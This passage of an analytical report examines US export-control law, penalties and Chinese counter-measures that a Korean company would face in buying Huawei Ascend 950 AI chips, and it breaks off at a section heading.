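The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that BIS presumes to involve a violation of US export controls. The Ascend 950 was not on the list as of November 2025. BIS calls the list illustrative and says it will update it as needed, so a buyer should check the current version before signing a contract. The 950's absence gives little protection, because the guidance also covers any chip that meets the technical limits of category 3A090 and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. It covers boards and servers as well as individual chips.

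BIS tells anyone planning to deal in such a chip to ask the supplier beforehand about two authorisations, one for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory and one for sending the finished chip from the factory to the designer or seller. For the 950, a Korean company would have to ask Huawei whether BIS had approved the transfers between Huawei and SMIC. A general assurance that the product is legal in Korea would not show that BIS had approved them.

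The only exception is for testing. BIS says it will not take enforcement action against someone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to determine what an individual chip can do. A laboratory that measures the speed of one 950PR probably qualifies. A company that runs its customer-service system on a few cards for three months probably does not, because it is using the chips to do business. Testing a 64-chip cabinet before a purchase is doubtful too, since the exception covers only an individual chip. This is a problem for buyers, because a test of one chip cannot show how a SuperPod performs.

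### Does the Ascend 950 fall into category 3A090?

Category 3A090 is an entry in the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled goods. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits

The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits makes formats comparable, so a chip that runs twice as fast on four-bit numbers as on eight-bit numbers gets the same score for both. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the category.

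| Chip or product | Speed (trillions of operations per second) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT, as announced | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Same chips in FP4 | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 950PR in the Atlas 350 card | 1,560 | 4 | 6,240 |
| 950DT in the Atlas 650E server | about 804 | 8 | about 6,430 |
| Nvidia H20, for comparison | about 300 | 8 | about 2,400 |

Every Ascend 950 product with a published speed is well above the 4,800 threshold, including those that fall short of the specifications Huawei announced in 2025. A chip would have to perform fewer than 600 trillion FP8 operations per second to fall below it. Huawei might sell such a version, since SemiAnalysis found many variants of the 950.

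Even that version would probably be covered. Category 3A090 has a lower tier for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 1.6. The Ascend 950's two dies total about 800 square millimetres, so a slowed-down version with a TPP of 4,000 would have a density of about 5.

These thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original limits of 2022. Lichtenbaum explains that Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just below the first set. BIS has amended the chip rules several times since, but apparently without moving the main threshold:

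- In January 2025, BIS (2025) added a note to the category about chips from advanced factories.
- In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licence applications and left the control list alone.
- In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only the deadlines in the January 2025 note.
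- The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended the control list again, but its summary mentions no new performance threshold.

The January 2025 note makes it even harder to argue that the 950 falls outside 3A090. Under the note, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in that category unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed some ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country, such as China, to which AI chip exports require a licence. The presumption binds the factory and the packager, not a Korean customer, but it affects whether SMIC needed a licence to deliver the chips.

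### How much legal force does the guidance have?

The guidance sets out what BIS thinks the facts are and how it intends to apply an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, but it is not itself a regulation. General Prohibition 10 does have the force of law, and Congress has put nearly the same ban into statute (*50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*). A company that persuaded a judge to ignore the guidance would therefore still face the prohibition, but it would gain the chance to make BIS prove that American technology went into the chip and that somebody broke the rules.

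BIS could also quickly turn the presumption into a formal rule, because export control law exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. BIS relied on that exemption for its April 2026 rule.

A buyer could try to rebut the presumption by showing either that BIS licensed the relevant transfers or that the chip is not subject to the EAR because neither its design nor its manufacture involved the listed American technology. Either would require records that only Huawei, SMIC and their suppliers are likely to have, and the buyer would have to convince BIS that the records were complete. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says that a company can overcome the presumption in principle but would find it challenging in practice. BIS does not say in the guidance what evidence it would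 accept.

Huawei could help by publishing an independently verified account of the software used to design the 950 and the equipment used to make it. But that would reveal to Washington which foreign tools SMIC still depends on, so Huawei has a strong reason to keep the information secret.

### Asking BIS for permission

The EAR's licence exceptions let companies make some exports without applying for a licence. None applies to General Prohibition 10, so a Korean company would need specific permission.

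Anyone may notify BIS's enforcement office that a violation has occurred and ask permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. The applicant must describe how and when the violation happened, the goods and their value, everyone covered by the request, what each wants to do and the final use. If BIS agrees, the approved activities are no longer violations.

The procedure suits an exporter that has found a mistake in its own records. A Korean buyer of Ascend chips would have to explain what happened between two Chinese companies, and its application would be written evidence that it knew of a probable violation. If BIS refused, the buyer could hardly go ahead and later claim ignorance.

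A distributor reselling the chips may also need an ordinary licence for the transfer. BIS requires licence applicants for AI hardware to add up the TPP of all the chips involved. For a 1,024-chip SuperPod at the announced speed, the total would be about 8.2 million.

BIS would probably be reluctant to approve. In Lichtenbaum's reading, it wrote the guidance to deter companies from using advanced Chinese chips instead of American designs, as a Korean company seeking a cheaper alternative to Nvidia would be doing.

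BIS has granted a more general pardon before. After the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in April 2004, BIS let people use and service many less sensitive goods that exporters had sent there illegally, if they reported how the goods had arrived. For more sensitive goods it required a licence but promised to look favourably on civilian uses. BIS could write a similar rule for Ascend chips already in use abroad, although it wrote the Libyan rule after Washington had changed its policy towards the country.

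### Can the United States regulate a Chinese chip in Korea?

The obvious objection is that the United States should not regulate the use of a chip that a Chinese company designed, a Chinese factory made and a Korean company runs in Korea. States ordinarily regulate conduct on their own territory and by their own citizens and companies. Crowell & Moring notes that the restrictions apply to non-Americans anywhere, even when the only American connection is the asserted use of American technology.

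The American reply is that the United States may attach conditions to the export of its software and machines, and that those conditions extend to what people make with them. Otherwise a company barred from buying an American chip could use American tools to make an equivalent one. Congress has authorised BIS to regulate re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and the EAR's section on Libya states that the ban on dealing in tainted goods covers "a non-U.S. Third Party".

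This reasoning is more convincing for Huawei and SMIC than for their Korean customer. A chipmaker that uses American technology can know that conditions come with it. The Korean company did not obtain that technology or agree to the conditions, and it may be several steps removed from both. For example, a machine built outside the US from an American design may be used to make a Chinese chip, which a distributor then sells in Seoul. Congress gave BIS this power, but that is more likely to settle the matter in an American court than in a Korean one.

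Winning the argument might not help the buyer much. Courts generally do not enforce another government's regulatory fines, so BIS could struggle to collect one from a Korean company with no US assets. But BIS can still tell American suppliers to stop selling to that company. The buyer also has to consider China, which has threatened legal action against those who help enforce the US guidance.

### Penalties and the enforcement record

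BIS can impose civil penalties without a criminal trial. The Export Control Reform Act caps the penalty for each violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT, the chips in a 1,024-chip SuperPod would cost about $20.5 million, so the maximum penalty for buying them would be about $41 million. BIS could treat buying and using the chips as separate violations.

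Criminal penalties require more than the knowledge described above. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine for each violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A Korean executive who approved the purchase after receiving legal advice about the guidance would be at greater risk of criminal liability than one who had never heard of the guidance.

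BIS can also issue a denial order, which restricts a company's access to anything subject to the EAR. Other companies must obey the order too, including in some transactions within a single foreign country. For a Korean company that relies on Nvidia chips or American software, a denial order could cost far more than a fine. The US Defense Department can separately suspend a company from government contracts over export violations. BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List without finding that it broke the law, if officials decide its activities harm US national security or foreign policy.

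A company that reports its own violation can expect BIS to count this in its favour, though it could still be prosecuted. BIS counts a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against the company.

The legal analyses published after the guidance mention no penalty against a foreign user of Ascend chips. In August 2025, Lichtenbaum reviewed how General Prohibition 10 had been used and described companies' self-reported exports and the Russian aircraft, but no case over a Chinese chip. He wrote only three months after the guidance, so there may have been a case since. Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to use the guidance as groundwork for enforcement. Until BIS brings a contested case, nobody will know whether it can prove a violation with its statement of "high probability" or must produce evidence about a particular chip and factory.

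## What Korean companies could lose by buying

A Korean company's risk in buying Ascend 950 chips depends mainly on how much it needs from the United States. Samsung and SK hynix need American permission to equip their factories in China, and many cloud operators need a steady supply of Nvidia chips, while a provincial hospital needs neither. BIS is not known to have brought a case against a foreign user of Ascend chips, so any estimate of how likely the US is to act is a judgement about what its officials could do and would have reason to do.

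### Losses under US law

For most companies, the worst outcome would be losing access to American goods, software and technology through a denial order or being added to the Entity List. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes a second BIS document, issued on the same day as the Ascend guidance, about foreign companies that help train AI models for Chinese developers. BIS said it might add such companies to the list, even if they had broken no rule, when the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That warning doesn't cover a Korean company that uses Ascend chips only for its own work, but it might cover one that rents them to a Chinese developer.

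Entity List restrictions on a company do not currently apply automatically to its subsidiaries. BIS has written a rule that would extend them to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). If the rule returns, listing the parent of a Korean group would do far more damage.

Even without any action by BIS, a bank could refuse to finance a SuperPod to protect itself, because General Prohibition 10 covers financing. The prohibition does not mention insurance, and an insurer that declined would be making a commercial choice. Both refusals remain hypothetical because there is no known Korean purchase to finance or insure.

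Two American procurement laws matter to companies that sell to the US government. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses Huawei telecommunications equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the contract. An accelerator card may not count as telecommunications equipment, but a SuperPod is harder to exempt because it includes Huawei networking equipment.

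The other law concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, to which it added Huawei in 2021. The Pentagon will have to stop contracting with listed companies and then, by 2027, stop buying their products through third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *U.S. Expands Military Blacklist with Major Chinese Tech and Auto Firms*. That would affect a Korean supplier that passed Huawei hardware on to the US military, but not by itself one that used the hardware in its own offices.

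### The October 2026 ban on devices with Huawei chips

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for sale in the United States, lists Huawei among the companies it considers national security risks. On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from the listed companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). Its earlier rules had allowed these companies' parts in otherwise lawful devices.

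The new rule took effect on 13 October, and the FCC first used it nine days later. The agency blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because both contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

This FCC rule should not affect a company that runs Ascend chips in a Korean data centre, because it covers the parts inside a device, not the servers used to train the device's software. However, a Korean manufacturer that built an Ascend module into a robot or camera could be unable to sell that product in the United States.

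The table estimates the other losses for four kinds of buyer, assuming the purchase became public. The ratings are rough because there are no past cases to count.

| Possible loss | Distributor | Cloud operator using Nvidia | Samsung or SK | Hospital, university or small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List or denial order | Low to moderate | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Delay or refusal by US suppliers or officials, with no formal penalty | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | Low |
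| Refusal by a bank | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Loss of US federal contracts | Low | Low | Low to moderate | Very low |

### A distributor

A distributor that imports, sells and repairs SuperPods is the most likely of the four to face a formal penalty. It does more of what General Prohibition 10 forbids than anyone else in Korea, and it is easy to find because it has to advertise. BIS could also deter many potential buyers with a single case against a distributor.

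The distributor's losses would depend on what else it sells. If it also handles American servers or software, a denial order would stop much of that trade. Its American partners might leave before any order was issued, to avoid being drawn into an investigation.

The risk continues after the sale because a maintenance contract commits the distributor to servicing the chips for years, and BIS could begin to enforce its guidance more strictly in that time. Withdrawing from the business would also be difficult, since even returning unsold stock to Huawei could breach the prohibition.

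Selling through a separate subsidiary would give the parent some protection, because the suspended 50% rule extends a listing from an owner to the companies it owns, but not from a subsidiary to its parent. BIS could still list the parent by name.

### A cloud operator that depends on Nvidia

After a denial order, a cloud operator could keep running its existing Nvidia chips, but it would struggle to get new ones, or spare parts and software updates for the old ones. Even without an order, a supplier that cannot meet demand might prefer customers whose legal position is simpler.

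The operator could not count on keeping the purchase secret. Arnold & Porter notes that BIS advises sellers of advanced chips to visit and audit their customers' data centres, and to check especially carefully any site with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers. BIS wants these checks to catch American chips on their way to China, but an auditor would also notice sixteen Huawei cabinets.

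The purchase makes sense only if the risk of losing Nvidia's supply is small. As a rough calculation, suppose Huawei charged $10,000 for a 950DT, a quarter of the price that Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's B300. The chips in a 1,024-chip SuperPod would then cost about $10 million. On Cunningham's estimates, about 330 B300s would do the same inference work for about $13 million, so the operator would save about $3 million. If losing its supply of Nvidia chips would cost the operator $300 million, the saving is worth the risk only if the chance of that loss is below 1%.

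The calculation is different for an operator that cannot get Nvidia chips at all. It would gain the revenue from opening months earlier, which could be worth much more than $3 million. It would also have less to lose, at least until Nvidia chips became available again.

### Samsung and SK

US officials could hurt Samsung or SK without proving anything about Ascend chips. Samsung makes about 40% of its NAND flash (storage memory) in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and SK hynix makes 30 to 40% of its DRAM (computers' working memory) in Wuxi, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권* on the Korean news site iNews24.

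Until the end of 2025, both companies could bring American chipmaking equipment into these factories without applying for individual licences. SK hynix's exemption, called Validated End User status, had no end date. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) explains that Washington revoked the exemption and now issues annual licences that limit quantities. The licences cover equipment that keeps a factory running, but not equipment for expanding it or upgrading its technology. SK hynix received its licence for 2026 and, in early November, was still negotiating the one for 2027.

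The ban on upgrades may be less strict than it sounds. *Reuters* (2026), Kommersant's summary of a report by the news agency, says that both companies are modernising their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory, and that Samsung said it was coordinating its work closely with Washington. Either the licences leave room for some upgrades or the companies are using equipment that needs no licence.

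SK hynix's factory in Dalian shows how a delay in US approval can hurt a Korean company. SK hynix wants to install American equipment in an empty cleanroom there, which it argues is not an expansion. US officials have neither approved nor formally refused the request. According to Nam, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads BIS, told the company in late October that Washington did not want more American equipment going to China for expansion or upgrades.

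The delay also affected American interests. SK hynix had hoped that profits from Dalian would help its subsidiary Solidigm pay for two factories in New York State costing about $45 billion, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report from early December that Solidigm had given up its option to lease the land. If officials will hold up a licence with that much American investment at stake, they could easily hold one up over a purchase from Huawei.

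No US official is known to have linked these licences to Ascend chips. But Kessler's office handles both, and an annual licence gives it a regular opportunity to raise the subject. A formal penalty is much less likely, since cutting off Samsung or SK hynix would disrupt memory supplies to Nvidia and other American companies.

The buyer might be a telecoms or IT company in the same group as a chipmaker, rather than the chipmaker itself. Under US law, liability would normally stay with the company that bought the chips. Similarly, Section 889 applies to the company that signs the government contract, so a purchase in Seoul would not automatically disqualify an American subsidiary. Officials could still treat the group as a whole when they consider a licence.

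Samsung's recent conduct suggests it would not take the risk. After the November 2026 rule tightened controls on advanced chips made for Chinese customers, Samsung told some of these customers it would stop certain shipments until it had US licences. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, names ByteDance and Baidu's chip business Kunlun as Samsung customers.

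### Limits on HBM sales to China

Samsung and SK hynix have another reason for caution, because both make HBM, which Huawei needs. Since December 2024, BIS has required a licence to send HBM to China, including stacks made in Korea with American technology. The rule applies to stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre, which includes the HBM in modern AI accelerators. An HBM3 stack, for example, supplies about 819 GB per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB per second per square millimetre.

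BIS applies different rules once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, and controls the finished chip according to the processor's performance. Korean HBM can therefore still reach China legally inside an Nvidia chip that the US government has approved for sale there, but Samsung cannot send the same stack to Huawei without a licence.

Epoch AI suspects that some 950DTs contain HBM smuggled through distributors of Samsung memory. If so, a Samsung company that bought them could be buying back its own group's products. The company would have trouble convincing BIS that it didn't know where the parts came from, and the purchase would raise questions about how Samsung supervises its distributors.

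### A hospital, university or small firm

General Prohibition 10 makes no exception for small users, but BIS would gain little from pursuing a hospital with a few Ascend servers. A denial order could still do serious harm, since many hospitals rely on American scanners and software.

The hospital is more likely to suffer from what happens to its supplier. If BIS penalised the distributor, or the distributor stopped selling Huawei's products as a precaution, the hospital might own a machine that nobody in Korea would repair. Reselling the machine would be a further breach of the prohibition. A small buyer should ask who would take over the servicing, and keep its software able to run on other chips.

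Universities often have American connections that they would not count as business. An American partner might refuse to do joint research on Ascend chips, and Section 889 forbids spending US federal grants on the Huawei equipment it covers. A start-up with no American customers today could still lose a future American investor or buyer, who would probably ask about its hardware. Replacing the servers would not erase a past violation.

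### Chinese penalties for following the US guidance

Refusing to buy from Huawei can also carry a legal risk in China. On 21 May 2025, eight days after BIS issued its guidance on Ascend chips, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that any organisation or individual helping to enforce the US restrictions could be breaking Chinese law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). BIS had by then removed the words "anywhere in the world" from its press release but kept the guidance, according to *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

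The ministry was relying on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, whose Article 12 lets a Chinese company sue anyone who harms it by carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure. Officials can also order the offender to change its behaviour. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* found only one publicly known case. A European company had refused to pay nearly 100 million yuan for finished work because the United States had sanctioned its Chinese contractor. After the contractor sued, the European company obtained a US licence and paid. A Korean company that has never ordered from Huawei is in a very different position because it owes Huawei nothing.

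China has expanded these powers since April 2026. Decree 835 lets the government act against companies that cooperate with foreign measures Beijing considers improper. Officials can seize or freeze a company's assets in China, restrict its trade and investment, and do the same to companies it controls, as 정 of iNews24 explains. Decree 834 lets officials investigate a foreign company that violates "normal market transaction principles" by breaking off normal business with a Chinese company.

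Chinese lawyers disagree about how far Decree 834 goes. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) describes a broad reading, under which the decree could cover a company that stops buying because of another country's laws, even without hostile intent. The paper favors a narrower reading that leaves ordinary commercial decisions alone. The tests would be whether the contract allowed the company to stop, whether the company gave reasonable notice, and whether it singled out Chinese suppliers.

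On either reading, not ordering is safer than ordering and then cancelling. After signing, a Korean buyer could face US penalties for going ahead and Chinese penalties for pulling out. A cancellation clause would help, but its wording matters. Geopolitechs raises the question of whether a promise to comply with the US guidance might itself count as helping to enforce it. Companies can, however, request an exemption under Decree 835.

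Beijing has begun to use its new powers, but not over AI chips. It has invoked Decree 835 twice, to stop people from cooperating with European Union investigations of the security company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order under separate blocking rules from 2021, forbidding compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil. In June the commerce and finance ministries imposed restrictions on 56 American entities, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

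On 30 November 2026, US officials warned American companies about six of China's new decrees (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). The Chinese commerce ministry said the warning smeared the country's laws and business environment (闫, 2026, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes US business advisory on China*).

China seems unlikely to punish a Korean company that quietly buys from another supplier. Penalties would become more plausible if the company cancelled a signed order and publicly blamed US law. Samsung and SK hynix have the most to lose because Beijing could act against their factories in China, while a hospital with no assets there has little to fear.

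### Could China delay a SuperPod?

China's own export controls could also complicate a purchase. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, and 23 are in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A SuperPod is a computing cluster, and some of the proposed additions involve computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

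The catalogue regulates technology, such as designs and manufacturing methods, not finished products. The draft covers ways of making memory but not chips or solid-state drives (Downing, 2026, *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*). If the ministries treat clusters the same way, Huawei could ship SuperPod hardware without needing a licence under this catalogue.

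Installation and training are less certain. Huawei's reported preparations in Korea include technical training, which can transfer technology. Decree 837, which covers Chinese companies' investments abroad, requires them to get permission before passing on restricted technology, even by sending engineers or training local staff, as 정 explains. A final entry limited to cluster design would probably not affect a Korean customer. If it also covered setting up and tuning clusters, Huawei could need a licence before its engineers did that work in Korea.

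Sales could be delayed even before the list becomes final, because companies have had to register certain technology transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, so there is no sign that Beijing wants to keep SuperPods out of Korea.

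China separately controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. ETNews' *[테크 차이나] 중국 부품에 왜 최종사용자를 묻나…수출통제가 바꾸는 구매 순서* (2026) describes a buyer who agrees a price and pays a deposit before learning that the Chinese supplier needs an export licence and a certificate naming the final user and purpose. Whether a SuperPod needs a licence depends on its specifications, who will use it and for what. A Korean company should ask Huawei about this before paying, and should make any deposit refundable if China refuses a licence. A signed certificate would also give any US investigator who obtained it written evidence that the company intended to use the chips.

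## What Washington has done, now and in two earlier cases

The US government appears to have said nothing in public about Huawei's plan to sell Ascend chips in South Korea. Searches in English and Korean up to 6 December 2026, five months after 정 reported the plan, found no statement on it from the government or Congress. None of the searches mentioned the White House by name, so they could have missed a remark by one of President Trump's advisers. When Malaysia announced an Ascend project in 2025, the first American reaction came from one of his advisers.

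Washington's silence gives a buyer no legal protection. BIS's guidance of May 2025 covers Chinese advanced chips in any country, and BIS does not have to repeat it each time Huawei enters a new market. Officials may be waiting for a named customer before objecting. They may also have spoken to the Korean government privately, as they did in 2013 when the mobile operator LG Uplus bought Huawei network equipment.

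American politicians have also been preoccupied with the opposite problem, American chips reaching China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), would be a likely critic of any Huawei sale to an ally. But in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), on 16 November, he welcomed a new rule on Chinese access to American chips. Two days later the committee publicised a television interview in which he discussed Nvidia and urged Congress to pass export-control legislation.

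### Promoting American AI and discouraging Huawei's

The United States wants other countries to build their AI systems on American technology. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it aimed to share this technology "with trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, according to the Namibian newspaper New Era. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order setting up a programme through which groups of American companies can propose export packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The government can support these packages with loans and diplomacy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the general aim in November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*.

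Selling even a few hundred Huawei chips in Korea would work against this policy. Korean engineers would find and fix faults in Huawei's CANN software, one of the company's main weaknesses against Nvidia. Huawei could also show the system to buyers elsewhere. A SuperPod that a Korean company had chosen over Nvidia would impress them more than one in China, where companies have fewer alternatives.

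In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. That gave Washington some reason to wait, but his estimate is out of date if Epoch AI is right that Huawei will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Others doubted that controls would preserve a long American lead anyway. A report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called a lead of more than a year or two "unrealistic" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

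The export programme offers less to Korea than to a country that struggles to get American chips. Korean companies can already buy Nvidia's best products without a US licence. They complain about price and waiting time, and an export package does not increase the number of chips Nvidia's suppliers can make. Cheap American credit might win over some buyers. For the rest, Washington has to rely mainly on the threat of penalties.

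That threat is harder to defend because the United States has been willing to let China buy comparable American chips. In January 2026 BIS eased its licensing policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 has twice the Ascend 950's announced speed in FP8. A Chinese company could therefore use an H200 with the right licence, while a Korean company risked a penalty for using a slower Huawei chip.

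American officials could answer that the two policies concern different things. Under the guidance, the objection to an Ascend chip is that somebody probably broke the law to make it, regardless of its speed. They could add that selling H200s to China and discouraging Ascend sales in Korea serve the same commercial purpose of taking customers from Huawei. But this second answer supports the Korean suspicion that Washington is protecting Nvidia's market as well as US security.

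The policy on sales to China may be changing. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to AP's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The H200 is the H100's successor, with more and faster memory, so his account conflicts with the January policy.

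A tariff that accompanied the January policy could in principle raise the price of Nvidia chips for Korean buyers. Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers abroad, and as Mayer Brown describes it, the duty applies whichever foreign country the customer is in. Chips shipped directly from Asian factories to Korea would avoid it, so Korean buyers comparing quotes should check the shipping route.

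### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China announced nothing about Huawei's sales abroad after their 2026 summits. After a meeting in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump met Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails. The Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, and Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

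They may have discussed Ascend chips privately. China has wanted the May 2025 guidance withdrawn since BIS issued it, and the United States bargains with its export controls: it has suspended the 50% ownership rule for the Entity List as part of a trade truce with Beijing. It also uses new controls to apply pressure. BIS released its November rule on the day Trump left for China, and Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings.

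But a Korean company should not buy in the hope of a deal. General Prohibition 10 would remain in force even if Washington suspended the guidance. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so a later administration could bring one over a purchase that this one had ignored.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS wrote the new rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips that they cannot legally import. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre even if nobody could ship the same chips to China without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

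The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000 at the speed used earlier for comparison, so about 220 of them, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would reach the threshold.

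| Provision of the November 2026 rule | Effect on Korean companies |
|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese companies above the threshold | Applies in Korea, as everywhere else |
| Licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | None on deliveries in Korea, but it covers a Korean company's data centre in any of the five |
| Fewer ways for chip factories and packagers to show that a customer's chip is outside category 3A090 | Affects Samsung's contract manufacturing for Chinese designers |
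| Formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Little, because Korea was in the scheme's top tier and BIS never enforced it |
| Possible measures against countries that tolerate evasion | None at present, but BIS does not limit the warning to the five named countries |

The rule therefore matters to a Korean cloud operator with Chinese customers, even one that never considers Huawei. Operators that already supplied such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A Korean company building a data centre in Malaysia is also at a disadvantage to an American one, because companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can avoid the five-country licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements.

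None of this makes it illegal to buy an Ascend chip. BIS describes the rule as a control on computing power "based on U.S. technology", and its summary does not mention Huawei. The rule could apply to Ascend hardware only indirectly, through its coverage of category 3A090 products, which appear to include the Ascend 950. A Korean operator renting Ascends to Chinese companies might then need to consider the threshold. A single 1,024-chip SuperPod, with a TPP of about 8.2 million, would be below it.

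### Could Washington punish Korea as a country?

BIS lists severe measures it may consider against countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule, including restrictions on imports from those countries, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. It could also put the foreign companies or people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

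Each of these would hurt Korea badly. It sells large quantities of chips and cars to the United States, and it belongs to Country Group A:5, the close partners that can receive many controlled goods without individual licences. Requiring licences for Nvidia chips would make a shortage worse. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so Washington could impose this requirement quickly.

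But the warning is about evading this rule by letting Chinese companies get American computing power without the required licence. A Korean company that buys Ascends for its own use does not do that, and may even leave more Nvidia chips for others. Korea would be much more exposed if its data centres secretly rented Nvidia chips to Chinese developers.

An official could connect the two by arguing that Huawei technicians working in a Korean data centre might gain access to Nvidia equipment there. BIS has not argued this, and an operator could reduce the risk by keeping the systems in separate rooms with separate staff. The rule is better evidence of how far Washington might go in a serious dispute than of how it regards Huawei's Korean sales.

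Korean companies and the Korean government can still try to influence the details, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Samsung could ask for clearer conditions for its foundry, and cloud operators could ask how to calculate the threshold when several data centres share work.

The rule could also help Huawei in the five countries it names. iXBT, the Russian site that published Darth Sahara's article on the Korean sales, reported on 27 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping AI servers to four Asian countries, probably the four Asian ones in the rule. A Malaysian company that cannot get Nvidia servers has a much stronger reason to consider Ascends than a Korean company that can.

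### The rule and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

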